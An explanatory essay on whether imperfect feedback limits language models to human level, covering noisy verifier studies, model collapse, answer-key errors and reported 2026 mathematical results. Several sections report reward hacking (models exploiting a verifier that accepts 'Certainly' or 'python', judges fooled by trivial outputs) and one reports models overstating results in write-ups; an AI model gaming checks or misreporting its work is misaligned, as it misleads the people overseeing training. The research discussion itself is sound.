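| Verifier's verdicts | Scores of the three right answers | Scores of the five wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | +1.29 each | −0.77 each |
| Rejects one right answer | +1.73, +1.73, −0.58 | −0.58 each |
| Accepts one wrong answer | +1.00 each | +1.00 for one, −1.00 for four |
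| Reverses every verdict | −1.29 each | +0.77 each |

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* why learning can work despite a great deal of noise. Reversing every verdict in a group exactly reverses the scores, so if a verifier does this to a random share p of groups, the average score is 1 − 2p times what it would have been without errors. With 40 per cent of groups reversed, the average score is a fifth of its normal size but still favours the right answers. The same factor, 1 − 2p, determined how much extra data Angluin and Laird's customs officer needed.

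Verifiers may also wrongly accept and wrongly reject at different rates. The strength of the signal is then roughly

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A verifier that accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 30 per cent of right ones has a J of 0.6. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues) models how such errors affect training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the model predicts that learning slows when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. Experiments on programming tasks matched these predictions, although accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones at the same J.

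### How often real verifiers are wrong

Verifiers make many mistakes even in mathematics and programming, where checking looks easy. A program that compares answers as text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four versions of widely used mathematics checkers accepted 54 to 95 per cent of correct answers written in a different form, though such checkers seldom accept a wrong answer.

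Software tests more often make the opposite error of accepting a faulty program, because they check only the cases someone thought to test. On 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, an attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Language models used as judges can be even easier to fool, and some have approved an answer that consisted only of a colon.

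A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to the exactness of Go's rules, but it only checks that a proof proves the formal statement it was given. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof can solve the wrong problem. RLVR has therefore produced its gains with feedback that is often good but rarely exact.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

Two studies in 2025 suggested that a model could improve even with very bad feedback. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with extra pretraining on mathematics, under several kinds of reward. To create wrong labels, they took the model's most common answer to each problem, kept the problems where that answer appeared to be wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating it. The table gives the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

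| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Shao and colleagues found one way training could bring it out. Qwen often reasons by writing computer code, even though it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 61 per cent of the time with code and 28 per cent without it. Training with wrong or random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 per cent to about 90 per cent or more.

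In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace this to clipping, which can strengthen behaviours that are already common. Suppose that clipping lets a token's probability rise by at most a fifth of its current value in one update. A token at 1 per cent can then rise only to 1.2 per cent, while one at 90 per cent can rise to 100. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but the limit cuts off more of the upward pushes for the rare token than for the common one.

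Other models gained little from the wrong and random rewards, and some got worse. Even Qwen gained much less on problems written after its training. On those problems, every reward other than the correct answer changed its accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, neither model completed any problem. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic. It improved steadily with correct rewards, did not improve reliably with random rewards, and quickly lost its ability to do the arithmetic when only wrong answers were rewarded. *Spurious Rewards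 Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that misleading rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

Memorized tests are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of the open model OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards. Each prompt contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5. Since the prompts contained nothing to solve, the training can only have made the model better at using what it already knew. The paper reports the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers the related explanation that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are.

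Gains from random rewards therefore provide little evidence about premise 2. They show how far below its best a model can perform before training, and a model that only recovers what it learned from human text has not gone beyond that text.

The other study, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them. With 40 per cent reversed, the rewards still contained information, and the model rose from about 5 per cent on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. With 50 per cent reversed, the rewards were uninformative and training failed.

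Here too, part of the improvement came from abilities the model already had. Lv and colleagues reached a peak of 70.2 per cent by rewarding phrases such as "First, I need to" and ignoring the answer. The gain did not last, because the model began repeating its reasoning until it ran out of space.

### Were the wrong labels really wrong?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used. In a first sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise a correct answer written in another form. Zhu and Kang then searched the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, and removed 16.4 per cent of it, leaving 12,769 problems with labels that were almost certainly wrong.

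The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixtures of correct and wrong labels. Average accuracy over five tests was 1.5 points lower with 10 per cent wrong labels than with none, and 9.8 points lower when every label was wrong. With every label wrong, accuracy on individual groups of tests fell by between 8.5 and 10 points, and the model did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Five algorithms that might have handled wrong labels better did not recover the lost accuracy, even when 50 per cent of labels were wrong.

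This partly corrects the earlier result. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the model trained on wrong labels scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct labels. After the cleaning, the gap was 9 points. Even then, the model trained on wrong labels gave more accurate first answers than before training. It had also become more consistent, but when Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

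Zhu and Kang also studied real human errors, using a data set of questions about databases and the queries that answer them. They checked 600 examples by hand and found mistakes in 372. Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals made five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate. The mistakes therefore lowered accuracy even in the largest models.

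Cleaner labels are clearly worth having, but the most informative result for premise 2 is the 1.5-point loss when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. If learning required exact feedback, the loss should have been far larger.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of error. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Random reversals don't depend on what the model does, whereas a label taken from the model's own mistakes rewards the same mistake every time, and the model finds that mistake easily. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the model earned about two and a half times as much reward from wrong labels as from correct ones.

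Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguished wrong labels that a model might produce from those it would never produce. If the model never produces the wrong label, the verifier rejects all its attempts, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model sometimes produces the wrong label, training makes that answer more common. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 problems. Before training, its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 24.8 per cent.

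| Wrong labels | Never produced by the model | Never produced, with repair | Produced by the model | Produced, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The repair method relies on correct labels to improve skills the model also uses on mislabelled problems. Early in training, the model's most common answer therefore becomes right more often, even where the label is wrong. If one answer stays the most common and its share keeps growing, the method replaces the label with that answer. When half the labels were wrong, more than 90 per cent of the answers it selected were right. The method resembles a student model correcting a weaker teacher and has a similar limit. When 90 per cent of the labels rewarded the model's own mistakes, there was too little correct feedback to start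 the process, and the repair recovered little.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on the base model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct labels with each model's most common wrong answer. Small Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of labels wrong. Llama models got markedly worse results at 50 per cent, and so did Qwen on puzzles about graphs, which are rare in pretraining text. Llama fitted the wrong labels almost as quickly as the right ones, often with reasoning that did not support its answer.

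Rahman and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions. After that, it could learn even when 70 per cent of the labels were wrong. The better preparation had made it more tolerant of noise, with no change to the feedback.

These results conflict less with Zhu and Kang's than they seem to, because a model can improve and still fall short of one trained on correct labels. Rahman and colleagues mostly asked whether a model still improved, while Zhu and Kang asked how far it fell short. Rahman and colleagues also used only problems that the model already solved in some of its 16 attempts, so it was always capable of finding the right answer.

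The effect of wrong feedback also depends on the task and the pattern of errors. Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short programs. When the verdicts in up to 20 per cent of groups were reversed, the model scored within 1 point of its noise-free score. At 30 per cent, it scored about 2 points lower. The uncertainty was larger than these differences. Reversing 10 per cent of individual verdicts did more harm than reversing the same share of whole groups, although some of those comparisons rest on one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought errors within a group would only slow the model down.

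### Errors a model can exploit

The most dangerous mistakes in feedback are those a model can learn to cause. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to an otherwise perfect verifier for sums with decimals. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. Rejecting right answers in a particular format also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format.

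The effect was different when the verifier wrongly accepted answers. In one run, it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with the word and then did most of the arithmetic properly, but every answer now earned a reward, right or wrong, so training stopped improving it. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 under a perfect verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and invented its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

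The fault mattered even though few early answers contained "python" and the verifier would have looked nearly perfect in an ordinary test. In another comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer led only to a plateau, while one that accepted them on just one side caused a collapse, even though it made fewer errors. A verifier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can safely learn from it.

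The same thing happens with faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with a language model as judge. The judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and eventually 94 per cent of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". The distinction between random and systematic errors in pretraining text applies here too, except that reinforcement learning can steer a model towards the errors. In Go, the only way to get the reward for winning is to win, and this lack of a loophole may have mattered more to AlphaGo Zero than the exactness of the feedback.

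### Training on a model's own output

AlphaGo Zero improved by training on games it had generated itself, but language models can deteriorate when they train on their own text. Shumailov and colleagues called this deterioration "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

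Rare things disappear first. Suppose an expression appears in one in a thousand of the sentences a model writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the expression, and if the next model never learns it, no later model can bring it back. Each model also adds its own errors, and the next model trains on them because nothing in the process separates good sentences from bad ones.

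The experiment assumed that each generation's text largely replaces what came before. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) and kept everything, adding each generation's output to the original data. For a simple linear model, they proved that replacing the data makes the error caused by noise grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large. If the data accumulates, the error after n generations is at most

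1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original, which never exceeds about 1.64. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when data accumulated. Keeping real data prevents a decline in this way, but does not by itself make each generation better than the last.

Selecting training examples can add information from outside the model. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues trained models on synthetic data for two tasks, calculating the eigenvalues of matrices and summarizing news articles. Unselected data made the models worse, but using a verifier to choose the better examples prevented this, even when the verifier was imperfect. AlphaGo Zero and RLVR also add outside information at every step, through a game result or a checked answer.

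Without this outside information, a model that rewards itself can get worse with training. A common method treats the model's most frequent answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that this often helps for a while on small sets of problems, but that in one large study every reward that came from the model itself led to collapse by roughly 1,000 training steps. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within 260 steps, while the model's measured reward kept rising.

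A little outside checking made a large difference. For each of three models, accepting the most common answer only if Lean could verify a proof of it worked about as well as training on the true answers. One model averaged 35.4 per cent across nine tests, against 35.6 with the true answers. In another study, correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

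### How good the feedback has to be

Feedback does not have to be exact, or even more accurate than the model. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, each verdict was right 60 per cent of the time, and the model reached 72 per cent. A single verdict carried little information, but the errors were random, so the average over many verdicts still favoured better attempts. Feedback does have to distinguish better attempts from worse ones on average, in cases where the model cannot yet do so reliably.

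A wrong label can also produce mostly correct feedback. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the model's most common answer was right on 37 per cent of problems at the start of training, yet 92 per cent of the rewards based on that answer were correct. The wrong attempts varied so much that few matched the wrong label, and the verifier correctly rejected the rest. Counting the errors in an answer key can therefore greatly overstate the errors in what a model learns from it.

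The feedback must also stay informative as the model improves, which is harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no answer key and rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. It also rejected 49 per cent of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6 per cent on the easiest. On the hardest problems, such a verifier could favour wrong answers.

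That would matter most for a model approaching the limits of human ability. A human rater who cannot follow an advanced proof is in the same position as this verifier, but the rules of Go determine the winner equally well for beginners and champions. The experiments with noisy rewards do not test models near those limits, because their models were learning to solve problems that people had already solved. The results make it unlikely that a superhuman system needs error-free feedback, but they do not show that a judge with human limitations could train one.

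## Where language models have exceeded people, and where better data would come from

In the autumn of 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Like other large language models, they had first been trained on imperfect human text, so their results directly test whether such text limits a model to human level.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

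A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets all the conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all takes twice as long for every variable added. Faster algorithms exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, so the time still grows exponentially.

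OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that an internal model had refuted the hypothesis. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the new algorithm takes 2 to the power of

n × log log n / √(log n)

steps. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c, however small.

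Anthropic published its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached the result independently, according to Самойлова (2026) in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, and both companies released proofs in the proof checker Lean.

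The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every choice unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Only a proof, not timing the algorithm, could therefore have established the improvement. Szeider also compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found the statement correct, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

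Once the result was out, people quickly found simpler proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted theirs by 28 October, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem. People could evidently understand the refutation, but nobody had found it in 27 years.

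Theorists had also written many papers that assumed ETH was true, for instance to argue that certain graph problems have no fast algorithm. They knew it was unproved, so their papers were not false. But a model that only repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have favoured ETH.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

A rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place and keeps points in the plane perpendicular to the axis within that plane. The axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation. Such subspaces are harder to find in spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The invariant subspace problem is whether every operator on a Hilbert space that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. A Hilbert space has both lengths and angles, and an operator is a rule for moving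 its points that respects addition and scaling. A subspace is closed if it contains the limits of its own sequences.

In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no such subspace on Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but the angles between them need not be defined. The question stayed open for Hilbert spaces until 2 December 2026, when Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs such an operator on a Hilbert space.

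*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes how the proof came about. An internal research version of Claude was already working on the problem when, on 5 November, it read a construction that OpenAI had produced in October to settle a more modest question, about subspaces that stay invariant under a whole family of operators. OpenAI's construction kept its building blocks separate, whereas Claude coupled copies of the same block through small disturbances and obtained the operator as the limit of ever larger finite ones. It had the proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then checked and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation.

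Anthropic's files list small differences between the Lean version and the paper, so someone had to check that the formal statement was the right one. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself ran the proof through three separate checkers, then traced every term in the statement back to its basic definition, confirming that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The auditors also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed. This change makes the statement false, and the proof failed, as it should.

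The public record on this problem contained mistakes. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, but a gap was found within days and they withdrew it. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper arguing for the same false conclusion. Claude's training text probably included some of this material, but Claude still found the opposite answer.

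People and models have also worked together on such problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof fills more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), and Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean code. No human referee could realistically read an argument that long, so checking it depends heavily on Lean. Because a mathematician took part, this work is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

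### How a checker turns rare successes into results

With the ETH refutation and the invariant subspace counterexample, language models settled two questions that no mathematician had been able to settle, so they did better on those tasks than the best individual human. These results refute the popular form of the argument, in which flawed human text by itself rules out superhuman performance. They don't refute the reconstructed argument, because the proof checker is an exact source.

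A checker is still useful after training, because it lets a model test many ideas and quickly discard the ones that fail. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound concerning the zeros of the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, first asked the model to try the hypothesis itself. It generated 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros.

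Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Among 3,000 attempts, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is right, and a proof checker will pick it out. A person or model that accepts every right attempt and 1 per cent of the wrong ones will accept, on average, three right attempts and 30 wrong ones, so about nine in ten accepted attempts will be wrong.

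### Work without a cheap check

The record is much weaker for ordinary professional work. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

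That preference also matters for training. A model that cannot tell that a human report is better than its own would give poor feedback on reports, and training on its judgements could reinforce the faults that Epoch's staff noticed.

An earlier Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), tested whether models could invent a method for training language models. Human researchers had recently found a good one, which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

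### Does accurate feedback explain the difference?

Apart from the October study, these results fit premise 3 well. Models surpassed people where a machine can check the answer and fell short where a person has to read and judge it. The October study fits less well because anyone can measure how well a training method works by training a model with it and testing that model. The feedback was therefore reasonably accurate, but expensive. A few thousand dollars buys a limited number of training runs, while a model can test thousands of mathematical ideas on a computer for very little. If feedback explains the difference between the two kinds of task, its price probably matters as much as its accuracy.

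Task length is a rival explanation. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. But Claude worked on the invariant subspace problem for at least nine days, so length cannot be the only obstacle. Length may do the most harm when early mistakes aren't caught before later steps build on them, in which case length and poor feedback are partly the same problem.

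Missing context is another obstacle. The statement of a mathematical problem contains everything needed to recognise a solution. A good Epoch report depends on what its readers already know, what earlier reports covered and what the staff consider a striking result, and much of that is not written down. The November study offers some support for this explanation, because two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, and a contractor also lacks an employee's inside knowledge. If context is the main obstacle, briefing the models better should close much of the gap without changing their training.

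The comparison also favours mathematics because of how people count successes. The famous proofs are the best results of unreleased models, and nobody lists all the problems those models failed to solve. Epoch chose its tasks in advance, used publicly available models and counted every result. A model that solved one open problem in a hundred would seem extraordinary if people saw only the success, but hopeless if they counted every attempt.

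Finally, superhuman work may be harder to notice outside mathematics. If a model wrote a better economic forecast than any economist could, a human grader might not recognise that it was better. This difficulty cannot explain Epoch's results, since the graders found obvious faults, but it could hide successes elsewhere.

A fair test would hold the task fixed and vary only the feedback. For example, researchers could give a model the same programming projects and background documents, with and without a reliable set of tests. Until such results exist, the need for accurate, easily obtained feedback is the best explanation, though missing context is probably part of the explanation too.

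### When the answer key is wrong

Most comparisons between models and people rely on tests with an answer key, and errors in the key can hide superhuman performance. If 5 per cent of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95 per cent, and a person who makes the same mistakes as the key can score higher.

Suppose the answer key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 50 questions. An expert who learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key gives the key's wrong answer on 40 of those and the right answer on the other ten. The expert also misses 19 of the remaining 950 questions.

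| | Answers that are right | Answers marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 1,000 | 950 |
| Expert who shares most of the key's mistakes | 941 | 971 |

The expert appears about two points better than the model but is really about six points worse. A model that has learned the same mistakes from its training text would gain in the same way. On this test, a score above 95 per cent is therefore a sign that the test-taker shares the key's errors or has seen the key.

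Errors in the answer key also distort the count of a model's mistakes when the model is nearly always right. If a model is right 98 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of the key's answers are wrong, about 7 per cent of the model's answers will be counted as mistakes, and roughly seven in ten of those will be mistakes in the key.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and asked people to check them. From the results, they estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong on average, and about 6 per cent in the ImageNet validation set. The errors could change which model looked best. On the mislabelled pictures, smaller networks gave the corrected answer more often than larger ones, which tended to reproduce the wrong labels.

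Tests for language models contain many errors too. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.5 per cent contained an error. In virology, 57 per cent of the questions they checked did. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test.

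The way people build hard tests helps to explain such high rates of wrong answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and that a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. It fails 190 of the 950 questions with correct keys. It is also marked wrong on nearly all of the other 50, because a right answer doesn't match the key. About 240 questions survive, and about 21 per cent of them have a wrong key, up from 5 per cent.

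Programming tests can also accept bad work. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. A model can therefore outscore a professional on the benchmark with code that a professional would not use.

The open mathematical problems avoided these difficulties because they had no answer key. For questions about the world, the closest equivalent is to have a model predict something nobody knows yet and then wait for the result.

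### Data above the human level

To surpass people at more kinds of work, models need to learn from something better than what people have produced. The research group Forethought argues in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a lack of such data would slow the process of AI systems rapidly improving their successors, but not stop it.

Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage. A company may want more examples of a kind it already has, better examples of the same skill, or examples of skills missing from its data. Quality matters most for surpassing people. Forethought describes a "human-quality ceiling", which is the best data that developers can readily obtain from experts or from things experts have made. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to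 learn from. Other companies turn complex existing software into exercises in which a model must rebuild it.

All these methods extract quality that already exists. Filtering web pages can bring the average closer to the best human work, but it cannot produce anything better than the best page. Developers or their models have to create any data better than that.

Forethought gives two reasons to think that models can help to make training data that is better than human work. First, a model can think for longer than usual. If it gives a better answer after an hour than after a minute, developers can train it to give the better answer in a minute, then let the improved model think for another hour. AlphaGo Zero used a similar cycle, training its network to choose the moves that its search had favoured. Second, setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Human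 experts already build exercises that lead models to produce work beyond the human level, so on this view progress becomes harder at that level but does not stop. Von Werra's remark that superhuman data would give superhuman models is compatible with this if models can help to make the data.

Thinking for longer helps only if it produces a better answer. In Go, the results of games repeatedly exposed bad moves. Without such a check, a model may use the extra time to elaborate a mistake, as the model that defended the wrong baking temperature did.

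### Would the slowdown happen once or keep growing?

Forethought's conclusion depends on the claim that losing human data makes every later step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months to develop. Development still speeds up if each generation takes 50 per cent longer, but it may not if that percentage grows with each generation.

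| Generation | No shortage | Every step takes 50% longer | Steps take 2, 4 and 8 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Second | 6 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| Third | 3 months | 4.5 months | 24 months |

The delay could grow if checking becomes harder as the work improves, as it did for the verifier that missed most of a strong model's mistakes. Proof checkers don't have this problem, so a constant delay is more plausible for mathematics than for business strategy. Forethought's best evidence that the delay will be small is that data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling, possibly without progress slowing.

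Forethought also expects a shortage of training text about new ideas, which it calls a "paradigm tax". Models understand current AI techniques partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. No such material exists for a technique that a model has just invented. Writing one paper about it and adding that paper to the next model's training text would help only a little, because today's models need to see an idea in many settings before they master it.

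The results from late 2026 are mixed on how large this disadvantage is. Claude took a construction that was only weeks old, changed it in an essential respect and used it to solve a harder problem. That suggests a model can sometimes work with a new idea after reading about it once, at least in a subject that is otherwise well documented. But in Epoch's October study, the newer models already had information about the human training method and still could not fully solve the task.

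### Tasks that leave no record

Reed sees a larger obstacle, which is that models become good at what they have a chance to practise, and for most tasks the necessary material does not exist. Programmers leave their work behind as text, so a model that predicts code is doing something close to programming. Most other work leaves only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours creating the data to train models in programming.

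Reed argues that better learning methods, the usual proposed solution, will not help where no data exists, even if they need a thousand times less of it. He also doubts that developers can simulate the missing data, for two reasons. First, a model that does not yet understand a task cannot assess whether simulated practice is improving its performance. Second, some information does not exist until people act. For example, customers have not yet decided how they will respond to a new product, and simulating their response would require data on their preferences in advance.

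A company that improved its models in isolation would therefore be optimising for its own tests. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He expects such models to appear close to superintelligence on those tests but disappoint outside the laboratory. He thinks superintelligence is possible, but that in most fields it will require putting models to work in the economy and learning from the results.

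None of this depends on errors in the training text. Chess commentary could be entirely accurate and still be poor preparation for playing chess. Reed's argument is a version of premise 3 in which a signal from the task itself is missing. He expects the economy to provide that signal, much as Silver and Sutton do.

### How much experience a better learner would need

Forethought's reply to arguments like Reed's distinguishes a skill from a method of learning. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, used the same learning method for both games. If automated researchers found a method as efficient as human learning, a model could learn each new job from about as much experience as a person needs, and that experience could be as messy as a person's. Forethought thinks companies could then gather the data for most jobs in a few months.

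Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the same disagreement through interviews with both sides. Tom Davidson of Forethought cites human learning as proof that such efficiency is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed. Reed replies that researchers would still have to find the right learning method by testing alternatives on a wide range of real problems, and that an isolated data centre has few of these apart from AI research.

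This seems to be Reed's strongest point, but it may apply less to the early stages than he suggests. AI companies have plenty of real AI research to test their models on, and Forethought notes that they would also have some tasks from elsewhere. They could learn whether a method works on unfamiliar jobs without data on every job, as long as their tasks were varied enough to reveal a method that works only inside the laboratory. Nobody knows how much variety that would take.

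Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could delay the earlier stage, in which models learn to do AI research as well as people. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good judgement about which experiment to run. Epoch's findings about reused ideas and first attempts fit that concern. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training exercises for AI developers, told Transformer that the supply of human experts limits the work. For example, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the number of good ones it can hire is limited.

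Money may relieve part of the shortage. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and that some people guess the companies use about a fifth of their computing power to generate data. Money helps less with tasks where feedback is slow. Self-driving cars could not learn in a few hours, as AlphaZero did through self-play, because safety and practical limits restrict how fast a car can learn on real roads.

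Transformer concludes that optimists and sceptics disagree more about when AI will surpass people at most kinds of work than about whether it will. Optimists expect the change to begin within months of AI being able to do its own research, while sceptics think it could take five years, 20 or more. Both accept that some answers depend on real-world results that AI can't speed up. A model might design a drug against ageing in an afternoon, but finding out whether it lengthens people's lives could still take 60 years.
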